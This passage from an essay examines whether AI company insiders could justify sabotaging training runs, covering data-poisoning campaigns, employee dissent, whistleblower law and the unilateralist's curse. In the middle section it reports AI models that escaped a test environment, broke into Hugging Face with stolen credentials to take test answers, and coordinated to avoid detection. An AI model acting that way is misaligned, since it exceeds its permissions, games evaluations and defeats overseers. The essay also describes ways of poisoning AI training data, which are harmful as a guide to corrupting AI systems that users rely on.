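The second appeal was more organised. Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, asks website owners to feed corrupted material to the crawlers that AI companies use to collect training data from the web. Futurism, summarising a report by the technology site The Register, said the project's members work for major US AI companies. On its website, the project endorses the view of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, that machine intelligence threatens the human species. Its stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An insider told The Register that regulation could not stop a technology that had already spread worldwide, and that "what's left is weapons".

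That remark weakens the case for the project. If nothing can stop the technology's advance, corrupted data can't stop it either, and the harm the data causes needs some other justification. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) reported that five people were behind the project and described a milder purpose, to expose the weaknesses of AI systems and draw attention to possible threats. Demonstrating a weakness would be easier to defend than sabotage, because one harmless, openly explained example would be enough.

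Poison Fountain may not be insider sabotage in the strict sense, because anyone with a website can take part without using access granted by an employer. But if its members do work for AI companies, they are accepting salaries from an industry whose products they are trying to damage, so the questions about loyalty apply to them too.

The organiser who described the project to the press stayed anonymous, presumably because an AI company would probably dismiss an employee who admitted to poisoning training data. Three researchers at Monash University in Australia add, in an article that Stuff (2026) republished, that people who do this may be breaking US or British laws on computer misuse. But anonymity weakens the group's best claim to attention, which is that its five members are engineers at leading AI companies and might know something that outsiders do not. The public cannot check where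 the five work or what they have seen.

#### Whether data poisoning is civil disobedience

The Monash researchers think data poisoning may be ethical civil disobedience if AI companies operate with the state's approval in ways that harm people's rights, such as rights to privacy, copyright or safe work. They quote Rawls in support and mention Rosa Parks, whose refusal to sit at the back of an Alabama bus led to a thirteen-month boycott.

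Neither comparison fits Poison Fountain well, because corrupted data does damage only if the company fails to recognise it. Rawls's definition requires a public act, and Parks broke the rule in front of everyone on the bus and under her own name. The researchers' argument works better for artists who alter their own pictures so that AI models cannot learn from them. They are withholding their work from companies that never asked permission to use it, and they would lose little if every AI company knew what they were doing.

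Marcin Wilkowski, a Polish blogger, is more sceptical. In *AI poisoning* (2026), he accepts that people can often manipulate AI systems. As late as February, for example, Google's AI search summaries described a Cantonese-speaking cat called Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath. But he finds it hard to see such tricks as resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

#### Harm to ordinary users and evidence of effect

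The main moral objection is that sabotage may harm people who have done nothing wrong. The Monash researchers point out that users trust AI systems too much, so a poisoned model could spread the harms that the poisoners want to prevent. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* gives the example of an AI medical assistant that gives excellent advice on every condition except one. It also notes that large AI companies filter and review their data, whereas the systems used by hospitals, banks and government agencies often learn from narrower sources with fewer security checks.

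If that is right, Poison Fountain could harm the wrong systems. The companies its members fear most are the best equipped to remove corrupted data, while a small developer of hospital software may have no way to do so.

There is little evidence about what the project has achieved. Futurism said at the project's launch that it was unclear how many websites would join or how easily companies would filter out the material, and nobody seems to have published a measurement since. The best-documented success came from a different group. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a community on the discussion site Reddit that had attracted 46,000 followers since January. Its members briefly got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo. The summary appears to have been correct again by August.

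The rabies hoax shows that a group of volunteers can plant a falsehood in a search summary, but it is weak evidence that they can slow AI development. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash, told AdNews that such attacks were "pretty effective" at influencing what an AI system reports. He also said that AI companies tolerate some poisoning because the rest of Reddit's material is so useful.

### What the publicity condition is for

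Poison Fountain satisfies part of the publicity condition, because its members have announced what they are doing and why, but not who they are. An OpenAI employee who followed the forum post's advice would satisfy none of it, because nobody would know that a protest was taking place. How much this matters depends on what openness is supposed to achieve.

#### Evidence of sincerity

Rawls saw accepting punishment as a pledge of sincerity. A saboteur who hides makes no such pledge, so other people have to guess at her motives. A case at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, shows how hard it can be to judge them.

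In August 2024 ByteDance dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, for interfering with the training of AI models. According to TechNode (2024), the company alleged that he had tampered with a research project in June and July because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated. ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and demanded a public apology. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) noted that it was unusual for a Chinese company to sue an intern, and for such a large sum. Rumours put the losses at tens of millions of dollars, but the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance called this figure exaggerated.

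Tian gave a different account in October 2026, admitting that he had stopped another intern's programs and had been wrong to do it, but denying that he wanted anything for himself. He said the other intern had been taking computing power and shutting down colleagues' work, and the team's leader had failed to deal with complaints. Tian told Bloomberg that he had acted to free computing power for other researchers and called it a "vigilante act", according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix. In a podcast he said he had intervened about five times over ten days.

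Some of his former colleagues dispute this. They circulated a document, which three of them backed by name, saying that the interference had affected two projects for four months. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) summarises both accounts. According to the document, Tian sat in on the meetings where the team tried to find the problem, and the people affected lost a lot of research time and were under considerable stress. ByteDance insiders quoted in 凤凰网's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) said he at first denied everything and blamed another intern.

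A Beijing court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected ByteDance's 8 million yuan claim. The company's appeal was still pending in October 2026. By then Tian had raised nearly $30 million for his own AI company. Reznicek went to prison after confessing to a crime she had committed for a public cause.

Nobody has suggested that Tian was worried about human extinction, but if he had been, his colleagues would have seen the same unexplained failures and lost the same months. A saboteur acting out of spite could just as easily claim afterwards to have feared for humanity, and the claim would be hard to disprove. Tian's explanation may be true, but it carries little weight because he gave his full account two years after his dismissal, when he had investors to reassure. It would have been much more credible if he had volunteered it before anyone suspected him.

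#### Correction and judgement by others

Openness also lets other people point out mistakes, as happened on a small scale with the forum post. Its author had accused Altman of siding with the government against private companies, and a reader pointed to a statement in which Altman opposed the government's threat to penalise Anthropic. Another reader checked a video clip the author had cited and found nothing in it as inflammatory as the post implied. The author disputed some of this and stood by the overall argument, but admitted writing the post in haste and asked whether to withdraw it and write a better one.

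A saboteur who keeps her plan to herself never has that conversation. If she confides in anyone, she will probably choose a friend who already agrees with her. Her mistakes also matter more than a blogger's, because she cannot undo a ruined training run the way a blogger can withdraw and rewrite a post.

Other people also need to be able to judge whether the engineer was right. Anyone can assess Poison Fountain's published argument without knowing who wrote it, but they can't assess evidence that its members may have seen at work and haven't shared. The engineer's case depends almost entirely on evidence of that kind.

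#### Why she cannot announce it

The usual reply is that a warning lets the authorities prevent the act. This applies fully to the engineer, who would lose access to the company's computers within an hour of giving one. Secrecy is also sometimes plainly right. Nobody thinks a family hiding refugees from a murderous regime should inform the police.

This reply defeats the demand for advance notice, but whether it excuses the rest of her secrecy depends on whom she is hiding from. The family is hiding from the people who would commit the murders. If only the company's managers would stop the engineer, and they would do so to protect a launch date, her secrecy resembles the family's. But if an independent regulator would also stop her after seeing all her evidence, she is hiding from the people best placed to tell her that she is wrong.

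She can get some of that correction without revealing the plan by showing her evidence to competent people who do not share her fear and asking them what is wrong with it. If they find nothing, she has a much better case and some allies who might make sabotage unnecessary. If the evidence is too confidential to share outside the company, she could still show it to a sceptical colleague.

#### Confessing afterwards

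Disclosure after the act looks like a reasonable compromise between advance notice and secrecy. The saboteur keeps the advantage of surprise but gives up her chance of escape. She shows her sincerity almost as clearly as if she had given notice, and a court and the public can question her. Disclosure comes too late to save the training run, but it can limit further damage. Colleagues can stop looking for a fault that does not exist, and the company can clear anyone it wrongly suspected and avoid releasing a damaged model by mistake.

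To achieve this, she would have to confess soon, before anyone suspected her, and tell the company everything she had changed. Reznicek and Montoya waited about two months after their last attack to confess, but the delay misled nobody because the burnt machines were obviously damaged.

However, if the engineer's colleagues believe the run failed for technical reasons, they may spend weeks looking for the cause, and those weeks could be most of the delay she achieves. Once she confesses, they can restart from a saved copy. Confessing early may therefore lose her the time she gained, but if she waits, she has to lie to her colleagues every day.

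Confessing afterwards thus suits only sabotage whose effect would last even if everyone knew about it, as in the case of the regulator who needs two weeks to act. If the delay lasts only while the engineer's colleagues are deceived, she has to choose between being accountable and keeping the delay. She would have to choose before she acted, because once the run has failed, each day of silence adds to the delay she wanted, so she will always have a reason to wait another day.

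## Open dissent at AI companies and the last resort condition

Whether sabotage could be a last resort for the engineer depends partly on how lawful dissent has fared at AI companies. Since 2018, people in her position have signed petitions, resigned, spoken to reporters and helped outside auditors, and several have lost their jobs.

### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

In 2018 Google was working for the US Defense Department on Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would let the contract lapse the following year. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms.

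The protest almost certainly caused the decision. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. Google was also free to withdraw the promise its employees had won, and in February 2025 it deleted the ban on weapons and surveillance from its principles.

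Staff protested again in early 2026, when nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their employers to resist military pressure for looser limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. This time, OpenAI still took a military contract.

Maven is encouraging for a worried engineer in one way, because the pledge lasted more than six years, far longer than a ruined training run would delay a project. However, Maven was a small contract that Google could give up with little loss. A company that builds frontier (most advanced) models would find it much harder to give up its next model, because that model is most of its business.

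### The right to warn

The next dispute was about whether employees could speak at all. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

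The letter, which VentureBeat printed in full, asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism and to set up an anonymous channel to directors, regulators and independent experts. It also asked them not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed, which was in effect a last resort condition for disclosure.

In May, before the letter appeared, OpenAI had already released former staff from their promise not to criticise the company, so the letter shouldn't be credited with that change. It probably had more influence on legislation. A federal bill introduced the following year would protect AI workers who report serious dangers even if no law has been broken. The signatories had pointed out that existing protections did not cover such reports.

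### Pacing the Frontier

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated test environment. The models had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and had taken the answers to the test they were being given. A week later, staff at the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. One policy specialist told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that many signatories did not want a pause.

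In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by 2 August. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi cited an early estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed.

Whether the statement counts as dissent is debatable, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it and both companies endorsed it. Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On that point at least, its employees were asking the government for something the company already supported.

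Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction, thought the wording was far too mild. He said that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed like that about the chance of it collapsing. thezvi replied that the wording was deliberately vague so that people could sign regardless of how large they thought the risk was.

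The 2026 letter's mild wording also means that employees have not yet tried a stronger letter. In an earlier online discussion, one safety researcher at a large AI company said it would be a shock if even 50 lab employees publicly asked for a halt that included their own employer. The 2026 letter did not test that prediction because it asked for much less.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

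Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned publicly on 8 September 2026. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to HCAMag's *Anthropic researcher quits, warning AI could 'kill us all'* (2026), he told the Wall Street Journal that in the most aggressive scenarios things could be out of control by the end of the next year.

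Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. That makes it hard to accuse him of promoting his employer. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety so far, but he worried that competition would eventually force it to cut corners.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend (alignment science), replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. A colleague, Samuel Marks, added that more senior employees were more worried (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that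 AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

Hubinger's estimate doesn't directly support the engineer's own 10%, because his covers every AI system that anyone builds over ten years, while hers is about one model. Even if his is right, the risk from any particular training run could be far smaller. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, took a calmer view of the incidents that alarmed both men. He told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that they had generally been security incidents so far, and that better security practices might be the more attainable place to start. He declined to predict the future.

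Hubinger's example is still useful to her. He published one of the most alarming statements an employee could make about his own industry, and he was still working at Anthropic when Hall wrote about it days later, so an employee of at least that company could say this openly and stay.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Events at OpenAI were less reassuring. On 1 October 2026 the company confirmed that it had dismissed three people from its safety teams, later identified as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had allowed to examine the incident.

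OpenAI said the three had gone "outside established company procedures" in handling sensitive information (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). It later said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said each had broken policy more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company did not publish details. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes its allegation as one of a pattern of misconduct.

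Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press and said they did not believe they had exceeded their job mandates. Korbak said a manager had told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them with outsiders, and had consulted board members and executives. Wang said she still had access to an executive's inbox because the IT department had not removed it when she asked. She said she had opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

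Outsiders cannot settle this dispute. The researchers' account is more specific, but OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing the information it says it was protecting. Both sides agree that Wang opened the email and that Balesni shared documents. They disagree partly about whether such actions broke the rules, and the researchers say that OpenAI was still writing some of those rules during the investigation.

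In an earlier case, OpenAI fired two researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, said the company dismissed him after he shared a safety document with outside researchers. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he also said that human resources had formally warned him for sending the board a memo about security.

Even if these dismissals were all fair, they could discourage other employees from speaking. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, and their safest response is to say less to outsiders. OpenAI said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included clear rules for working with external safety organisations. Publishing such rules would reassure staff more than repeating that the company does not fire people for raising concerns.

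### What the law protects

A worried employee's legal protection in December 2026 depends on where she works, what her job is and exactly what she reports.

| Protection | Status | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Staff responsible for assessing or managing safety risks, who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company | Contractors and most other employees; lesser dangers; disclosures to the press |
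| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A federal bill, introduced in May 2025 | AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a breach of the law | Everyone, until Congress passes it |
| The EU's reporting channel | Open since November 2025, with protection under the whistleblowing directive extended to reports about the AI Act from August 2026 | People who learn through their work of suspected breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former staff | Dangers that break no EU rule; in practice, probably, most jobs outside the EU |

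SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues think this threshold is too high. If an employee had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body, they argue, that person might have had no protection, because a break-in of that kind need not kill anyone or cause a billion dollars in damage.

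Extinction would meet the threshold, so an employee who fears it is more likely to be excluded because of her job. If she builds models and somebody else assesses their risks, SB 53 may not cover her, though she could take her evidence to a colleague it does cover. She would also need reasonable grounds for believing that the danger was specific and substantial, and a hunch about an unfinished model might not be enough.

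The federal bill would help her more because it does not depend on a count of deaths or on her having a safety role. In June 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress does not appear to have passed either version by early December.

### What the protests caused

A company or legislature may act soon after a protest but for other reasons. For actions taken in the summer and autumn of 2026, the obvious alternative explanation is the series of break-ins by AI agents, which came first and alarmed many of the same people.

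Several official responses had more to do with the break-ins than with any act of dissent. Members of Congress demanded hearings on the incident in August, in a letter to OpenAI from Congressman Casar's office. On 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, the sponsors of three state AI laws called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

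The July letter had some effect of its own. A week after it appeared, Representative Josh Gottheimer endorsed it, though he also cited the break-ins (*Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated the incidents, which Nolan describes as partly a response to the letter. If so, the letter was a modest success, but on 28 August, one month after it appeared, OpenAI began training a model that it said was significantly more powerful than any it had released.

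Coxon's resignation has the best evidence of influence on legislators. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that two days after he resigned, people close to negotiations between Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune said the three were working on an AI safety bill motivated largely by his departure. Anonymous sources may exaggerate, but these cited his resignation when they could easily have cited the break-ins. The two causes are linked, since Coxon told *Wired* that the Hugging Face breach had helped spur him to speak out. His resignation seems to have made senators feel they had to respond to what had been an alarming but technical story.

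On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill within a week. By 15 September there was still no consensus, and President Trump still opposed regulation (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026), and by early December Congress had still passed no law on frontier AI.

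On 12 September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access to OpenAI, much like an employee's. Coxon's resignation four days earlier could have prompted the promise, but so could Anthropic's similar earlier move or METR's critical report on the Hugging Face incident, published in late August.

METR's investigation may have mattered more than any of the protests, and it depended on employees doing their ordinary work. Korbak's job was to help outsiders understand what had happened. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI, describing how agents had coordinated to avoid detection and asking whether the company had limited the independent audit. An engineer who wants the authorities to act may therefore do more good by helping an auditor than by making a speech, although Korbak's dismissal suggests that helping an auditor may be no safer.

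### Whether the lawful options have run out

As Rawls recognized, nobody can try every lawful means. A rule that demanded it would also be easy to abuse, since someone who has already decided on sabotage could send a few hopeless memos just to satisfy it. A better test is whether any lawful means would work in time. This test can excuse the engineer from obviously pointless steps, but applying it requires a forecast, with a deadline and some idea of what counts as working.

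#### The case that they have

Coxon's warning would give her little more than a year. The Senate talks stalled within three weeks, and the federal whistleblower bill had still not become law a year and a half after its introduction. Google dropped its pledge once it no longer wanted to keep it. OpenAI has dismissed people whose job was to help outsiders check its work. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, at reported valuations of up to $2 trillion and more than $1 trillion respectively, so neither was keen on a long delay.

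Her best argument is that the people in charge already know about the danger. The point of whistleblowing is to give someone with power information they lack. But Amodei signed a letter warning that AI could develop beyond human control, and Marks says that the most senior staff are the most worried. They keep developing AI because they expect less careful competitors to do the same. If that is right, her managers might agree with a memo about the danger and still continue.

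#### The case that they have not

Open dissent drew quick responses in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the July letter within about a day, and a congressman endorsed it within a week. Senators were discussing a bill two days after Coxon resigned. California sued OpenAI less than four months after the company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. An engineer who feared a catastrophe in a year or two could wait for these processes, unlike one who feared it the following week.

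None of this stopped a dangerous model, as she may object, but it would be unfair to reject lawful action for failing to end the race and then accept sabotage for interrupting one company's part in it. Ruining a training run would not end the competition that drives her managers. The July letter was at least aimed at the right problem, because only an agreement covering every company would remove the fear of falling behind.

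Sabotage is a last resort only if no lawful option offers about as good a chance of reducing the danger. If the chances are similar, the insider should choose the lawful option, because it does not require deceiving colleagues or damaging anything.

An engineer who is prepared to risk prison for sabotage can't justify skipping lawful options on the grounds that they might get her fired, even though losing a job is a serious harm that nobody has a general duty to accept. Retaliation exhausts a lawful option only if it stops that option from working. This can happen if the company cuts off her access before she has collected enough evidence to convince a regulator, or if her colleagues are too frightened to confirm what she says. OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni did not silence them, and they reached a much larger audience afterwards.

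Employees also have promising options that hardly anyone seems to have tried. A California engineer could take her evidence to the state attorney general, who has already shown that he will sue an AI company over safety and who could ask a court to intervene if the danger was urgent. Staff could also jointly refuse to work. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in November 2023 after its board removed Altman, and he was back within days. They were defending their chief executive, but a similar threat over a dangerous model would put at least as much pressure on managers. If too few colleagues would join her, that is also useful to know. They may be afraid or have too much money at stake, or they may have found the same evidence less convincing.

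#### Who is entitled to judge

An insider's managers should not have the final say on whether lawful means have failed, because they have a stake in launching the model. She isn't a neutral judge either. By the time she asks whether sabotage is the last resort, she has probably spent months thinking about the danger, and she will see each disappointing meeting as proof that meetings are useless.

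The EU's whistleblowing directive, which deals with a similar problem, normally expects people to report to an authority before they go public. They may go public if the authority doesn't take appropriate action within a set period, usually three months. They may do so immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the danger is imminent or that the authority would do nothing. The insider first judges whether she has such grounds, but a court can later review whether they were reasonable.

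The directive protects only disclosure, but sabotage should meet a test at least as strict. Before acting, the engineer should be able to name the official or director who could stop the project, say when that person would have to act, and give evidence that they would not. She should also be willing to defend that judgment afterwards to people who can check it.

An insider considering sabotage can also check her judgment against other insiders' choices. More than 1,300 people with similar knowledge thought a public request to the government was worth making. She might discount their view because many of them had salaries and shares to protect. Coxon's choice is harder to discount. He gave up his Anthropic shares and thought control might be lost by the end of 2027, yet he still used his departure to ask other researchers to call for different conditions.

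## The removal of Sam Altman in 2023 and the problem of acting alone

In November 2023 four directors of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he had his job back within five days. The dismissal was not sabotage, because the directors had the legal power to dismiss him, announced the decision the same day and damaged nothing. But they acted on a judgement that their colleagues did not share, as the engineer would, and they had far more authority than she has.

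### Five days at OpenAI

The nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI was responsible for making sure that the company's technology benefited humanity. On 17 November, four of its six members removed Altman and took the chairmanship from his ally Greg Brockman. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. OpenAI's announcement (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

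The directors had more evidence than that. Sutskever had written a 52-page document about Altman's conduct, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He and other former directors testified about the dismissal in a lawsuit that Elon Musk brought against OpenAI and lost. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Sutskever had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", which Altman denied. The 2023 public announcement contained none of this evidence. McCauley testified that the directors heard at the time that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

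By the end of the following Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that Microsoft had promised to hire anyone who came. Sutskever signed too, and later testified that he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman returned under a new board that kept D'Angelo but not Sutskever, McCauley or Toner.

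The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review the affair. According to the summary that OpenAI published, the directors had acted within their powers but in a hurry, without a full inquiry or a response from Altman. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. The review also found that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal, so the staff who signed the letter were not taking a position on whether AI was dangerous.

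The directors ended up with less influence over safety than they started with. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for more powerful AI, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved her team and another that worked on keeping AI under human control. It might have done so anyway, but three directors who could have objected had left the board. California Insider reported that Altman later called the episode a governance failure because the board could legally fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work".

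### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a danger that arises even when everyone means well. If many people can each take an action alone, whether it happens tends to depend on whoever is most mistaken about its value. In one of the paper's examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

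Altman's dismissal does not quite fit this pattern, because no single director could have carried it out. Sabotage fits better, since one engineer with the right access may be able to do it alone. The philosophers also discuss projects that need everyone's cooperation. Any one person can spoil such a project, so the person with the lowest opinion of it decides for everybody.

Suppose that ruining a training run would in truth do more harm than good, and that each employee who could do it estimates its value with some random error. The standard deviation measures the typical size of those errors. If the act is harmful by two standard deviations, an employee will mistake it for a good one only when her error is more than two standard deviations in its favour, which happens 2.3% of the time. The chance that at least one of *n* employees makes this mistake is

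1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *p* is the chance for each of them. With 5 employees it is 11%, and with 50 it is 68%. The table gives the same calculation for acts that are less and more harmful.

| People able to act | Harmful by one standard deviation | By two | By three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 68% | 6.5% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 74% |

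These figures would be far too high as a forecast of sabotage, because they assume that everyone who thinks the act worthwhile goes ahead. Loyalty, fear of prison or doubt about their own judgement would stop most employees. But the figures do show that an engineer learns little from concluding that sabotage is right, because in a company with 50 people in her position, somebody would probably reach that conclusion even if it were badly wrong.

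A rational person can allow for this without consulting anyone. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that she ask what the act would be worth if her estimate were the most favourable in the group, since her decision matters only in that case. They calculate the threshold for acting when the act is as likely to be good as bad and people's errors are as large as the real variation in its value. If two people are able to act, each should go ahead only if her estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to one standard deviation.

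The risk of prison acts as a crude version of this threshold because it deters people from sabotage they think is only slightly useful. But it will hardly deter someone who expects 800 million deaths, and according to the theory, an extreme estimate like this is a reason for caution.

#### AI companies as unilateralists

The engineer can reply that her employer is also acting unilaterally. If several companies could each build a dangerous model, the one that most underrates the danger is likely to build it first. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, supports her. He argues that institutions usually limit the curse. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch them. But he thinks institutions protect least against rare disasters, in poorly regulated fields and with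 new technologies, and that future AI involves all three.

This is a good argument for taking the decision away from individual companies, but sabotage gives it to an individual employee. Armstrong himself advises people who can each block a project to raise their estimate of its benefits, because otherwise the most pessimistic of them will decide.

### Shared information and groupthink

The calculation assumes that people's errors are independent, but colleagues read the same test reports and talk to one another. In the extreme case, they all rely on a single report and either all make the same mistake or all avoid it. The chance that at least one of them wrongly favours the act is then 2.3%, whether there are five of them or fifty.

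Shared information therefore reduces the danger of having many people who could each act alone, but it also makes their agreement less reassuring. If five people judge independently, the chance that at least three wrongly favour the act is about one in 9,000. If they all rely on the same report, the chance is still 2.3%, and a vote among them is no better than asking one person. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply to the philosophers, makes a similar point about a population in which 90% of people take their opinions from one guru. The engineer should apply this to her allies as well as her opponents. If fifty colleagues all took their 10% estimate of the chance of extinction from the same forecast, she should count them as roughly one opinion.

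The staff letter at OpenAI proved that the directors could not win, but as evidence of whether they were right, it was also much weaker than 747 separate judgements would have been. Employees signed within three days, in view of their colleagues and with jobs available at Microsoft. The dismissal had also endangered a planned sale of shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Sutskever, who knew the evidence against Altman better than almost anyone, signed because he feared for the company.

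Worried employees may also tend to overestimate what sabotage can achieve. If so, even a company with only one such employee is at risk. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) make this point about optimistic estimates in general in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper. Allowing for the number of colleagues would not correct this bias.

### Deferring to the group

The philosophers propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who can each act alone should become less willing to do so, until the group can be expected to act no more often than it should. Sharing evidence helps, but people who have seen the same facts may still disagree. The philosophers therefore suggest that a dissenter can keep her opinion but let the group decide what to do, which they summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought".

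The engineer can defer to existing laws and customs, ask for a majority vote, or act only if she believes that most of the people able to act would approve. She can apply the last test without consulting anyone, so it works even for a secret plan. She would presumably fail it, because if a majority supported her, she could organise a joint refusal to work and would not need sabotage.

Scientists have sometimes halted their own research by agreement. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists suspended work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, over safety concerns. The pause lasted until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975. The example shows that a halt can begin with a group rather than one person acting alone, though AI companies have much more money at stake and would find such an agreement harder to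 reach.

#### When one person knows more

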